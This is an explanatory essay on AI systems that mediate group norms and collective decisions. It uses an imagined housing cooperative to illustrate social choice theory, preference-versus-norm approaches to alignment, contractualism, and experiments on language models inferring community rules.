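# AI systems that mediate group norms and collective decisions

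## Preferences, judgements, norms and the places where AI enters

An AI mediator is an AI system that drafts, selects, rewrites or scores what passes between the members of a group. Some write statements meant to express what a divided group has in common. Others choose which user-written notes appear beneath a post on a social network, or estimate which newcomers deserve trust. The operator is the body that builds, configures and runs the system, such as a technology company, a city council or the committee of an allotment society.

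Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) observe in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that much of the research on people and AI concerns one person dealing with one machine. An assistant with one user can ask that user a question and act on the answer, but a group gives many answers, and it is far from obvious that they can be combined. The members may not even be answering the same question. One may say what she would like, another what he thinks is true, and a third what she believes the existing rules are.

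### One dispute, several kinds of disagreement

An imaginary housing cooperative of 100 members must decide whether to allow them to let their flats to short-stay guests. Sixty members are in favour and thirty are against. The other ten work night shifts. They have no settled view on letting itself, but they sleep during the day and worry about noise from suitcases on the stairs at eleven and cleaners at noon.

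A preference is a ranking of options by how much a person wants them. A judgement is a yes or a no to a proposition, for instance that guests make more noise than residents, or that the lease already forbids subletting. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, model judgement as assent or dissent rather than a degree of confidence. People can easily accept a proposition that counts against what they want. A member may want the income from letting and still judge that her guests will wake the neighbours.

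A social norm is a rule of conduct that people follow because they believe that others follow it and expect them to. Sanctions usually back it. A sanction is a response by group members that penalises a breach, ranging from silence on the stairs to exclusion. Suppose nobody in an apartment building vacuums before three in the afternoon. The residents never voted on this rule or wrote it down, but a new tenant who breaks it soon notices their disapproval. Reputation is what other people expect of someone, given what they have seen or heard of that person's conduct. For example, if a resident's last guests held a party, the neighbours may expect the next guests to do the same.

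A collective decision commits the whole group, including the members who opposed it, to one course of action. A collective judgement is a group's answer to a question of fact, value or rule, as distinct from a tally of what each member wants. The cooperative could, without contradiction, judge that letting will be noisy and still decide to allow it.

A yes-or-no ballot would record the preferences of ninety members fairly well, but it would poorly represent the other ten, who care about a condition on letting and a norm that letting might weaken.

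Researchers aligning language models with social expectations often blur these distinctions. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) separates values, which are broad priorities such as equality, from norms, which are expectations about conduct in a particular setting, such as disclosing one's sources. It separates both from moral judgements, such as the judgement that lying is wrong. Its review of 281 papers found that researchers often left unclear which of these a system was supposed to follow, and whose.

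### What people expect of one another

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains social norms through two kinds of belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) presents her account, a person has an empirical expectation when she believes that enough of the relevant group follows the rule in situations of a given type. She has a normative expectation when she believes that enough of the group expects her to follow it, and perhaps that they may punish her if she does not. She prefers to comply only if she holds both beliefs. For example, a resident avoids vacuuming at noon because she thinks her neighbours also avoid it and think she ought to. If she stopped believing either, she might well start vacuuming then.

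People differ in how many others they think must follow a norm before they will follow it too. This makes norms fragile in a way that written rules are not, because a norm can collapse without anyone repealing it. For example, a resident might keep quiet as long as she believes that at least 80 per cent of flats do. Short-stay guests who have never heard of the norm then move into a quarter of the flats. She now believes that only 75 per cent are quiet, so she stops keeping quiet herself. Her neighbour, whose threshold is 60 per cent, keeps quiet until enough people like her have stopped.

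Social norms differ from other regularities in behaviour, such as habits and conventions. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever their neighbours did. Conventions, such as which sign language to use, depend on what others do. Once a convention exists, each person has an immediate interest in keeping to it, because someone who signs differently fails to communicate. Social norms usually run against immediate interest. It would suit each resident to clean at noon while everybody else waits. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) uses this difference to propose that AI agents could identify norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain.

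Normative expectations are beliefs about other people's beliefs, and people get them wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance, and because of it, a survey of members' opinions can misidentify a group's norms. A survey of those landlords would have found unanimous tolerance, but on Bicchieri's account, their belief that other landlords were divided is what would bear on a norm.

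### Who punishes, and why they bother

In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), the legal scholar Hadfield and the political scientist Weingast start from enforcement. They define social norms as a community's evaluations of behaviour as good or bad, which members can expect any typical fellow member to share. When conduct systematically follows these evaluations, the result is an equilibrium, a pattern from which nobody gains by departing alone. They try to explain what sustains this equilibrium where there are no police.

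In their model, two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller, who can profit at a buyer's expense. A buyer can respond only by refusing the next contract. The seller loses too little from one refusal to be deterred, but two in the same period are enough. Because a buyer also loses a deal by refusing, neither will do it unless she expects the other to join in, and each has her own idea of what counts as cheating. They need a public classification of conduct that both consult, and that each knows the other consults. This makes the threat of a joint boycott credible, so the seller behaves. The cooperative works similarly. If one neighbour stops taking in a noisy host's parcels, little will change, but the host might quieten down if everyone on the staircase did the same.

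Hadfield and Weingast draw the consequence that neither buyer's interests can be ignored. If the shared classification condemns too little of what one buyer cares about, she has no reason to bear the cost of boycotting, and deterrence collapses for both. ​

The argument shows protection only for people whose help is needed to enforce the norms, a qualification that appears in a footnote but deserves more prominence. Ninety residents can probably enforce a rule about bicycles in the hallway without help from ten night workers. Nothing in this part of the model gives the ninety a reason to protect the night workers' sleep in return.

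They reserve the term "legal order" for groups in which an identifiable person or body announces the classifications, such as the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland. Informal norms have no announcer, so an AI system that starts telling residents what their building's norms are may do more than describe them, because it gives everyone the same reference point for deciding whom to punish.

Scholars disagree about whether sanctions are essential to norms. *NormGym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can learn a community's norms, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. This definition is convenient for a test because sanctions leave evidence. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some norms involve no sanctions, and that some people comply even when nobody could catch them. A system that looks only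 for punishment will also tend to miss rules that everybody follows, because there are no violations to punish.

### Majority rule, and a vote that goes in circles

A social choice rule is a fixed procedure that turns many people's rankings or ratings into one result. Majority rule is the familiar case. List writes it as a sum in *Social Choice Theory*. Each vote in favour counts as +1, each vote against as −1 and each abstention as 0, and the proposal passes if the total is above zero. In the cooperative, the sixty supporters and thirty opponents give 60 − 30 = 30. The total stays at 30 if the ten night workers abstain, falls to 20 if they all vote against, and rises to 40 if they all vote in favour. Letting passes in all three cases, and the calculation takes no account of noise.

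Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only procedure that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds to added support, so that one changed vote breaks a tie. Equal treatment of voters is much of its appeal, but it also means that ten votes from people who are losing sleep count no more than ten from people who are mildly irritated.

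A third option brings a different kind of trouble. Let the cooperative choose between unrestricted letting, letting with daytime quiet hours, and a ban, and suppose that the members rank them as follows:

- 35 of the supporters put unrestricted letting first, quiet hours second and a ban last.
- The other 25 supporters and the ten night workers put quiet hours first, a ban second and unrestricted letting last.
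- The 30 opponents put a ban first, unrestricted letting second and quiet hours last, because they dread having to police them.

Unrestricted letting beats quiet hours by 65 to 35, quiet hours beat a ban by 70 to 30, and a ban beats unrestricted letting by 65 to 35. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, a possibility that the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. Whoever sets the order of voting can then pick the winner. If members first vote between unrestricted letting and quiet hours, and then between the winner and a ban, the ban wins. If they first vote between a ban and quiet hours, and then between the winner and unrestricted letting, unrestricted letting wins.

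### Why a group's judgement is not a sum

Groups have as much trouble deciding questions of fact and rule as they do questions of taste. Suppose the cooperative adopts quiet hours, and a committee of three has to rule on a complaint against a host. A breach requires both that the act took place and that the rule forbids acts of that kind.

| | Did the act occur? | Does the rule forbid it? | Was there a breach? |
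|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A three-member committee votes two to one that an act occurred and two to one that the rule forbids it. It also votes two to one that there was no breach, even though each member reasons correctly.

Legal scholars noticed the pattern in courts with several judges. Pettit pointed out in 2001 that it can arise without any legal doctrine, and called it the discursive dilemma. If the committee votes on the premises and derives the verdict from them, the host is guilty. If it votes only on the verdict, the host goes free, but the committee has no coherent reasons to offer. List and Pettit describe a conflict between responding to what members think on each question and keeping the group's views rational as a whole. In one of their examples, three workers consider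 whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the loss is bearable, but all three workers reject the sacrifice.

Changing how votes are counted does not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that, once the questions include two independent propositions and their conjunction, no procedure can do all four of these things: accept any combination of consistent individual views, always return a complete and consistent collective view, treat members equally, and settle each proposition by the same method from members' views on that proposition alone. Requiring more than two-thirds support would prevent the contradiction in the committee's case, but with three members that means unanimity, and the committee would then affirm none of the propositions.

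An AI mediator that drafts a reasoned ruling from those three sets of votes must override at least one majority to make the ruling coherent, and smooth prose can hide where it did so. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, go further and argue that a collective will has no form independent of the procedure that represents it. Even if that is not true of every question (whether the act occurred does not depend on the committee), the choice of procedure deserves as much scrutiny as the output.

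### Where AI enters

Revel and Pénigaud trace the technical history from opinion polls in the 1930s, which offered fixed answers to fixed questions, to online platforms where participants write statements and vote on each other's, and then to language models that read free text and write a synthesis. AI now enters group life at five places.

AI can infer norms. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) placed a language model among AI agents that replied only "No response." until the model followed their unstated rule, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble".

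AI can draft statements for a group. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, writes them from members' opinions and is meant to find common ground. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as propositions that participants accept for the purposes of the conversation, even if they don't deeply believe them.

AI can select from what people write. For example, Community Notes, on the social network X, picks out fact-checking notes supported by people who otherwise have little in common.

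AI can score members. Reddit offers its moderators a Reputation Filter, which uses signals such as an account's karma (a running score based on other users' votes) to hold back posts from likely spammers.

AI can also rewrite what group members say to each other. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered to improve users' draft posts with a language model, a feature it has since discontinued, according to *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026).

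Rewriting can affect how groups enforce norms, though it seems the most innocent of the five. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) measured how well trained classifiers could still detect social signals in messages after a language model had polished them. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifiers kept 98 to 100 per cent of their performance on content but only 67 per cent on politeness and 42 per cent on toxicity. The effect depends heavily on the model. Qwen3-14B changed far fewer words and left the social signals almost intact. Less toxicity is often welcome, but disapproval is itself a sanction, and people express much of it through tone. If a model makes a night worker's furious note to the host upstairs pleasant, the note may still convey that there was noise at noon but no longer that the neighbours will not tolerate it.

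## Choosing what the system should serve: preferences or shared norms

Before an operator can build a mediator for the cooperative, it has to decide what the mediator should achieve. The mediator could try to satisfy the members' preferences as far as possible, or it could uphold rules for living together that the members already share or could agree on. These two aims often lead to the same decisions, but they lead to different ones for the ten night workers. Their preferences count for little in a total of a hundred, while a norm of daytime quiet would protect their sleep.

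Much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, starts from preferences. Dönmez and Falenska counted 75 papers, among the 281 they reviewed, that treat alignment as a matter of aggregating and optimising them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue at length against this habit. Their case, joined to that of some allies, runs roughly as follows:

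1. People build their stated preferences out of values and context.
2. Nobody can always compare or add up preferences across people.
3. The people whose ratings train AI models already judge by the standards of a role, more than by their own tastes.
4. People who want different things live together by sharing norms.

Conclusion: a system that acts among many people should answer to norms they could agree on.

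### Preferences that change with the question

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a bare ranking of options leaves out a person's reasons, which are what carry over from one choice to the next. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several criteria, weighs the criteria against each other where she can, and then acts. For example, a member might think of the income when asked whether she wants to let her own flat, but of the noise of guests' suitcases when asked about the flat above hers. Both answers are sincere, but a mediator that recorded the first as "favours letting" would predict the second badly.

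*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) goes further and traces most preferences to social influence. It quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie's suggestion that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. It also describes how ordinary talk can distort what people learn from each other. Speakers usually mention their favourite option rather than their whole ranking. If half recommend one extreme and half the other, a listener never learns that they all rank the middle option second.

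The premise that preferences are constructed is well supported, but it is hardly a reason to reject them in favour of norms. Norms are constructed too, and are often arbitrary on Leibo and colleagues' own account. Some preferences also barely depend on context. A nurse coming off a night shift, for example, wants to sleep however the question is phrased. Still, because preferences can depend on context, an operator should ask people for their second choices and reasons as well as their favourites, and should be cautious about applying an answer from one setting to another.

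### Adding up what people want

Sometimes a person cannot put her own options on a single scale, and comparing options across a hundred people is harder still. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democracy where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not be indifferent, because slightly improving one would not make her choose it.

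Suppose the cooperative's members rate the three proposals from 0 to 10, in line with the rankings given earlier.

| Members | Unrestricted letting | Quiet hours | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 supporters | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 25 supporters | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 night workers | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 30 opponents | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 515 | 690 | 490 |

The option of letting with quiet hours wins easily if a point represents the same strength of feeling in everyone. But if the opponents feel twice as strongly as their ratings suggest, and the operator doubles their points, the ban wins 790 to 750. The operator can't tell from the rating forms which assumption is right.

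Some comparisons between people are still possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of one person's inconvenience in wearing a mask against another's severe illness, where nearly everyone can see which matters more. They argue that such a comparison needs a moral justification, which the arithmetic does not provide. The premise should therefore be that such comparisons cannot always be made, and critics of aggregation who say they never can go too far.

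### What Arrow proved

People often cite Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 as if it had closed the question. One online essay, *Social preferences are constructed, not aggregated*, sums up decades of social choice theory by warning that "you'll end up with a dictator or with people lying about what they want". The theorem is narrower than that. It concerns procedures that take a ranking of the same options from each member of a finite group, with ties allowed, and return one ranking for the group. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets it out, when there are more than two options no procedure meets all of these conditions:

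- It accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always returns a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- There is no one person whose strict preferences the group ranking follows in every case.
- If no individual changes how he or she ranks two options relative to each other, the group's ranking of those two does not change either.

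Majority voting breaks the condition against cycles, as the cooperative found. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its position in each member's ranking, breaks the last condition. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the cooperative's rankings give quiet hours 105 points, unrestricted letting 100 and a ban 95. If ten of the members who put unrestricted letting first move the ban from third place to second, the ban rises to 105 and quiet hours falls to 95. Quiet hours now ranks below unrestricted letting, although nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the usual way of training an AI model on comparisons pooled from many raters is equivalent to a Borda count, so a company that trains this way gives up Arrow's last condition, even if nobody there chose to.

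The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, and its conclusion can be avoided when preferences have some structure. If the cooperative were only choosing how many nights a year a flat may be let, and each member liked a number less the further it was from her favourite, majority voting among an odd number of voters would never cycle, and the median member's favourite would win. The theorem can also be avoided by collecting more than rankings. Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The table of ratings does add them, which avoids his theorem but requires the doubtful assumption about the opponents' points.

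Arrow's theorem doesn't favour norms over preferences either. Its five conditions apply equally to a group ranking three candidate norms and a group ranking three holidays. Leibo and colleagues also apply the result to a single person: a traveller's health-conscious side prefers the beach to the mountains, her adventurous side prefers the mountains to a foreign city, and her intellectual side prefers the city to the beach. If cycles like this made a group's preferences meaningless, they would make hers meaningless too.

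### What raters are judging

Companies train chat models partly by showing people pairs of answers, asking which is better, and adjusting the model towards the answers they choose. This is usually described as aligning the model with human preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that companies ask raters which answer is more helpful, more truthful or less harmful, not which one they enjoy. Someone can laugh at a joke and still mark it as harmful. In the terms used earlier, the raters supply judgements. Most users might say they would personally enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the company would still not know whether the model ought to do it.

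The evidence for this premise comes mainly from the instructions, which show what companies ask raters to do, not what raters actually have in mind. Raters who share a standard can also disagree about how to apply it. If most raters fail to notice an antisemitic trope, pooling their judgements of harm will produce a model that lets it through. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from among the people most exposed to the harm or, where disagreement is serious, giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Those may be good rules, but they do not follow from the principle of judging by the standards of the role, so somebody still has to decide whose interpretation of those standards counts.

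### Living together without wanting the same things

In *Alignment is social*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Hadfield argued that human societies get people to behave well by having them adjust to a shared classification of conduct, as in her model with Weingast, rather than by giving them the same preferences or averaging the ones they have. She therefore proposed building agents that can recognise a community's norms, training models to justify their conduct in ways that stand up in debate, and letting juries of people oversee what models do.

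Leibo and colleagues start from a similar position, rejecting the idea that humanity has a hidden common goal that a clever enough system could uncover. They think people will keep disagreeing about fundamental things however long they reflect. In their view, societies hold together because they have ways to settle or prevent conflict, one of which is a shared sense of what is appropriate. *Full-Stack Alignment* warns that AI agents unaware of norms could weaken these informal understandings. An assistant that checks guests in at all hours because the lease does not forbid it would be a small example.

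This is a persuasive description of social life, though societies also rely on votes, markets and people moving out. But the fact that people live by norms does not show that the norms in force deserve a system's support. Ten night workers are too few to cause serious conflict, so a theory that prizes the absence of conflict gives little reason to protect them. This is why the conclusion refers to norms that people *could agree on*, which may be quite different from the norms they have.

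### The contractualist proposal

Contractualists hold that a rule is justified if the people it affects would accept it under fair conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, turn this into something a designer could compute. For each possible arrangement *x*, take every affected person's gain over what she would have without an agreement, and multiply the gains together:

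Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x)

The best arrangement has the largest product of each person's gains, which economists call the Nash product. Everyone has to gain for the agreement to be worth making. Multiplying also avoids the problem with the opponents' points, because doubling one person's scale doubles the product for every arrangement and so doesn't change how the arrangements rank.

Working this out for every decision would take too many resources, so Levine and colleagues let a system use shortcuts. It can simulate the negotiation, work out what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or follow a rule, which they regard as the stored result of an earlier bargain. The system picks the method with the highest expected benefit after accounting for the resources it uses. In their example, a town bans noise after 10 pm, but every affected neighbour has agreed to a New Year's Eve party.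 A system that takes the rule's purpose into account would allow an exception, while a police officer unaware of the agreement would reasonably enforce the rule.

They tested whether language models can reason in this way on 240 cases, such as whether to open an unreachable colleague's protected file without permission. In half of the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved, including the person the rule protects. Models told to follow rules did poorly on these cases but well on the rest. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both kinds but produced the most text, and models told to choose a method to suit the case fell in between on accuracy and amount of text. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using the imagined bargain as their standard, so the near-perfect scores are evidence that models can carry out the method but not that it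 finds fair answers.

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose the best compromise among three health-policy proposals affecting three equal groups. In one case, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two, while another cut it by $51 for all three. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201. When the sum and product favored different proposals, people chose the one with the larger product far more often. Without charts, they did so in 116 of 216 answers, against 37 for the sum, and with charts they did so in as many as 165. The product also matched people's choices better than a rule that considers only the worst-off group, and better than sums with a penalty for inequality.

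The experiment did not compare norms with preferences, so it does not show that the public favors norms over preferences. As Moore and colleagues note, choosing the largest product is the same as choosing the largest sum of the logarithms of everyone's utility. The contractualist formula is itself a way of aggregating preferences, one that gives extra weight to whoever gains least. The participants were also all U.S. adults judging imaginary cases in which every group gained something, which is not true of the cooperative.

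If the building currently forbids letting, any change makes the thirty opponents worse off, so they have no reason to agree until the hosts offer them something, perhaps a share of the rent for the repair fund. If it currently permits letting, the night workers must pay if they want to sleep. The formula takes the current rule as given, and that rule determines who has to compensate whom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize this problem and lean towards a more demanding test, which requires a norm to have a justification that no affected person could reasonably reject. This test handles the night workers' case better, but it is much harder to compute, and people will disagree about what is reasonable.

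### Bad norms, silent members and reformers

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that norms can be unjust. They cite research showing that women take on more than their share of thankless tasks at work, partly because colleagues ask them more often. Everyone involved may think this appropriate, so a mediator that served existing norms would keep asking a woman to take the minutes. The contractualist reply is that the arrangement fails the test because the women could reasonably reject it. This seems right, but it means that existing norms are only evidence of what people might accept, and that all the justification comes from the agreement.

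A norm may also survive because nobody dares to oppose it. Leibo and colleagues mention societies where it is improper to talk about politics, so citizens never learn how unpopular their rulers are. The landlords who each thought the others were less tolerant were a milder case. An operator should probably respond by asking people privately what they want. But this uses preferences to check a norm, which is awkward for anyone who hoped to rely on norms instead of preferences.

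Communities also overlap. A night nurse belongs to the cooperative, to a hospital and perhaps to a mosque, and each has its own expectations about guests and noise. Leibo and colleagues would let each community adapt its own systems, since a single standard for a comedy forum and a technical help desk would suit neither. This works where people can keep the settings apart, but the cooperative's residents all share one stairwell. For shared systems, Leibo and colleagues accept that every design choice produces winners and losers, and that the losers need to remain engaged. They do not say which community should decide when two have a claim.

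Reformers are the hardest case because they begin by breaking norms. In a building where everyone vacuums at noon, the first resident to complain is the deviant. A system that learned its norms from the majority would advise her to let it go, and if enough people took such advice, the group's values could stop adapting, a problem known as value lock-in. Levine and colleagues offer an answer for cases where circumstances change. If half the building starts working from home, the system can set the old rule aside and work out a new bargain. Their approach does less for a reformer who thinks the old bargain was always wrong, because a negotiation simulated from her neighbours' present values will mostly favour them.

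### What the defender of preferences can say

The best formal argument for aggregation comes from the economist John Harsanyi, whose theorem of 1955 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out before rejecting its use. Suppose that the system and every person satisfy the standard consistency conditions for choice under risk, that people share the same beliefs about what will happen, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Then the system's ranking must match a weighted sum of individual utilities:

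U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Rejecting the conclusion means rejecting one of the assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that people can always rank their options, which is reasonable given the emigrant's dilemma. Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person gets. Harsanyi needed a separate argument for equal weights, based on what someone would choose without knowing whose life they would lead.

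A less technical defence is that people have preferences about rules as well as outcomes. A member can want to let her flat and also want a rule that stops her from doing so when it would harm the night workers. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply social choice theory to preferences of this kind, about how AI systems should be made, including what data to use, what to train for and whether to build a given system at all. They offer the theory as a way to analyse such decisions and do not claim that democracy is only adding up preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come close to this position. They would let copyright holders overrule the majority who would enjoy copied stories, and they accept that one could defend this veto as a policy everyone would prefer on reflection.

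The best argument for serving preferences may be about power. Someone has to describe a community's norms on its behalf, and in a mediated group that may well be the operator. Members can check that description by saying they do not want what it prescribes, but a system that counts only norms would treat their objections as further breaches to explain away.

Given these points, the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system should treat preferences as information about people's values, not as its final aim. Defenders of preferences can accept most of that. The two sides still disagree about whether a large enough total of preferences may override someone's good objection. Here the critics of aggregation have the better case, at least where the decision binds people who cannot easily leave.

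### Matching the target to the decision

If a question has the same answer whatever anyone wants, an operator should not use preferences or norms to settle it. For example, a few weeks of readings from a sound meter on the stairs can show whether short-stay guests make more noise than residents. If a mediator instead looked for a compromise between members who say yes and members who say no, its answer would not be based on any measurement. The group does still have to set a rule for how much noise is too much.

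The choice between preferences and shared norms also depends on who bears the consequences. Suppose the cooperative has adopted its rule, and a member asks an assistant whether to rent out her flat in August or lend it to her sister. The rule allows both and neither affects the neighbours, so the assistant should serve her preferences, not tell her what most members do with their flats. If she cannot weigh money against family, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have it help her think and not pretend to know which is better.

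The rule on lets fails both of these tests for leaving norms out. It has no correct answer independent of what people want, and it binds members who voted against it. The mediator should therefore look for terms that each affected group could accept, and use the ratings to see who would lose and how badly. Quiet hours plus a payment into the repair fund is a plausible candidate. The night workers should be able to block any version that ignores their sleep, and the opponents should be able to object that the payment does not make up for policing the stairs. A simple total would be good enough for choosing the colour of the front door, where the stakes are low and no loser has a serious complaint.

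It also matters whom the chosen norm binds. *Aligned with Whom* (2022) separates norms that society imposes on an operator, who passes them on to the system, from norms it imposes on the system directly. Binding the operator is enough if the operator complies and controls the system well. If the chair of the cooperative's committee runs a letting business, the members would be wise to write the quiet hours into the mediator's instructions, where members can check them.

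## Finding out what a group's norms are

An operator who wants a mediator to uphold the cooperative's norms first has to find out what they are. The operator can watch what members do and whom they punish, as a new tenant would, or ask them. A norm consists of both conduct and expectations, and watching mainly reveals the conduct while asking mainly reveals the expectations.

### Watching who gets told off

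Suppose that 90 of the cooperative's 100 members latch the courtyard gate behind them, and that 90 hang a wreath on their door in December. The two behaviours are equally common, but eight of the ten who leave the gate open get a remark from a neighbour, while none of the ten without a wreath does. This difference in how neighbours treat the few who act differently suggests that latching the gate is a norm and hanging a wreath is a habit.

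Thinking about a rule's purpose can help identify a group's norms. For example, a rule about closing gates makes sense because an open gate lets in thieves. But purpose is no guide to what *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls silly rules. Groups enforce these rules, such as many dress codes and greeting rituals, even though they have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare.

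Silly rules matter because nobody wants to punish alone, which was the problem Hadfield and Weingast's buyers faced. Serious offences are rare, so members seldom see whether their neighbours would still join in punishing them. Suppose the cooperative frowns on hanging laundry over the courtyard on Sundays. Somebody hangs out a towel, three neighbours comment, and everyone within earshot learns, with little at stake, that people in this building still enforce its rules. If towels hang there for a month without comment, members learn that enforcement has lapsed before they need it against anyone dangerous. In the 2018 model, silly rules made a group more robust and more adaptable when its members' confidence in enforcement was shaken.

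Wynn and colleagues go further and call such rules essential to a stable normative system. A model is weak evidence for a claim that strong, and silly rules also burden people, mostly newcomers. But an AI system that dismissed the laundry rule as pointless would misunderstand what the rule does for the building.

### A newcomer and a hidden rule

Wynn and colleagues used silly rules in their own experiment because language models are trained on text about most real norms. A model that follows a real norm may simply have learned it in training.

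In each trial, a newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, joined two background agents running GPT-5-nano. The three discussed difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds each. The background agents followed a rule about wording that the newcomer did not know. If the newcomer's latest message obeyed the rule, they shared their reasoning, which made the newcomer more accurate. Otherwise, they refused to help and gave no reason, which was the only sanction. Over the course of 50 questions, the newcomer moved from mostly watching to mostly taking part.

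Of the 48 rules, 38 were simple writing instructions, such as including a tick or staying under 30 words, and 10 used invented words, such as beginning every message with "gramblix".

The researchers first tried giving the newcomer a memory of its last ten discussions and nothing else. This barely worked. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent, and it largely failed to follow the rules even with a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, behind it. They then added what they call a normative module, a component that edits the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They built four:

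- Direct Edit rewrites the draft to resemble sample conversations between the background agents, without ever stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit first writes down a guess at the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to fit.
- Theory of Mind keeps a record of what each background agent seems to believe and expect, and revises its guess after every discussion.
- Contrastive compares the background agents' messages with newcomer messages that met with refusal, and looks for the difference. This is closest to the reasoning about the gate.

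The modules helped a good deal, but unevenly. Direct Edit had the highest average, with messages following the rule 61 per cent of the time. Infer + Edit reached 63 per cent with Gemma 4 31B but only 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B. Results also varied by type of rule, as these averages across modules and models show. Some of the categories overlap.

| Type of rule | Example | Messages that followed it |
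|---|---|---|
| Small local edit | Include a tick | 61% |
| Insert an invented word | Begin with "gramblix" | About 45% |
| Use a word at least so many times | "AI" at least three times | 42% |
| Control the whole message | Stay under 30 words | 32% |
| Replace a word with an invented one | "drendal" for "and" | 30% |
| Use a word an exact number of times | "true" exactly twice | 17% |

These figures depend on both working out a rule and following it. A model might work out that "true" must appear exactly twice and then lose count. But difficulty following rules can't explain all the results. With Qwen3 8B and Direct Edit, the newcomer began its messages with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when that was the rule, but with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time when that was the rule, even though the two rules are equally hard to state and to obey.

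More troubling, the newcomer copied not only the rule but also habits that the researchers had given to individual background agents and that nobody enforced. The setups that followed the rule best also copied these habits the most. Theory of Mind and Contrastive, which attend to sanctions, reduced the copying somewhat. In one case, the real rule was to include a lightning bolt, but the module's written guess also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", and gave a purpose for each.

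Copying everything is a reasonable precaution for a newcomer who keeps getting shut out without explanation, as long as copying has no downside. The researchers added one by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the background agents habits that took up space, such as opening with a sonnet. They told the newcomer about the limit. Preschool children in a comparable situation copy less when copying has a downside, but the models mostly kept copying and ran out of room for both the rule and the answer. The accuracy and compliance of Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the earlier trials, both fell by more than half.

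This is good evidence that the models were imitating behaviour without working out what the group enforced. It is less clear how far the result applies to real groups. The community in the experiment enforced one rule, immediately and every time, which residents sharing a staircase don't do. On the other hand, real norms usually have some purpose or precedent that a model could draw on. An earlier project, *Social Contract AI*, suggests that this has limits too. An assistant inferred how simulated players divided money in a bargaining game, but what it had learned carried over poorly when the players had to divide grams of medicine. A mediator that learned the cooperative's norms by watching the stairs might treat everything residents commonly do, such as latching the gate, hanging a wreath or owning a cat, as a requirement.

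### Models applying the rules of real communities

Researchers can test methods for inferring norms on data from Reddit, where real people face real sanctions. Each Reddit community, called a subreddit, writes its own rules, and volunteer moderators remove comments that break them. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) recounts how Chandrasekharan and colleagues inferred norms from these removals in 2018 by training 100 classifiers on removed and surviving comments. They found that some norms, such as the one against personal attacks, held across the whole site, while others were shared by groups of subreddits or specific to one.

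Current models are much better at the first kind than the last. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 subreddits with a comment from the same discussion that had drawn no objection. Models were given the community's description and full list of rules and asked which rule, if any, a comment broke. GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship, was right 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a system that always answered "no rules broken". It picked the right rule for about 43 per cent of the violations and wrongly flagged about 28 per cent of the other comments. Including the whole discussion, and not just the comment, raised accuracy by less than three percentage points.

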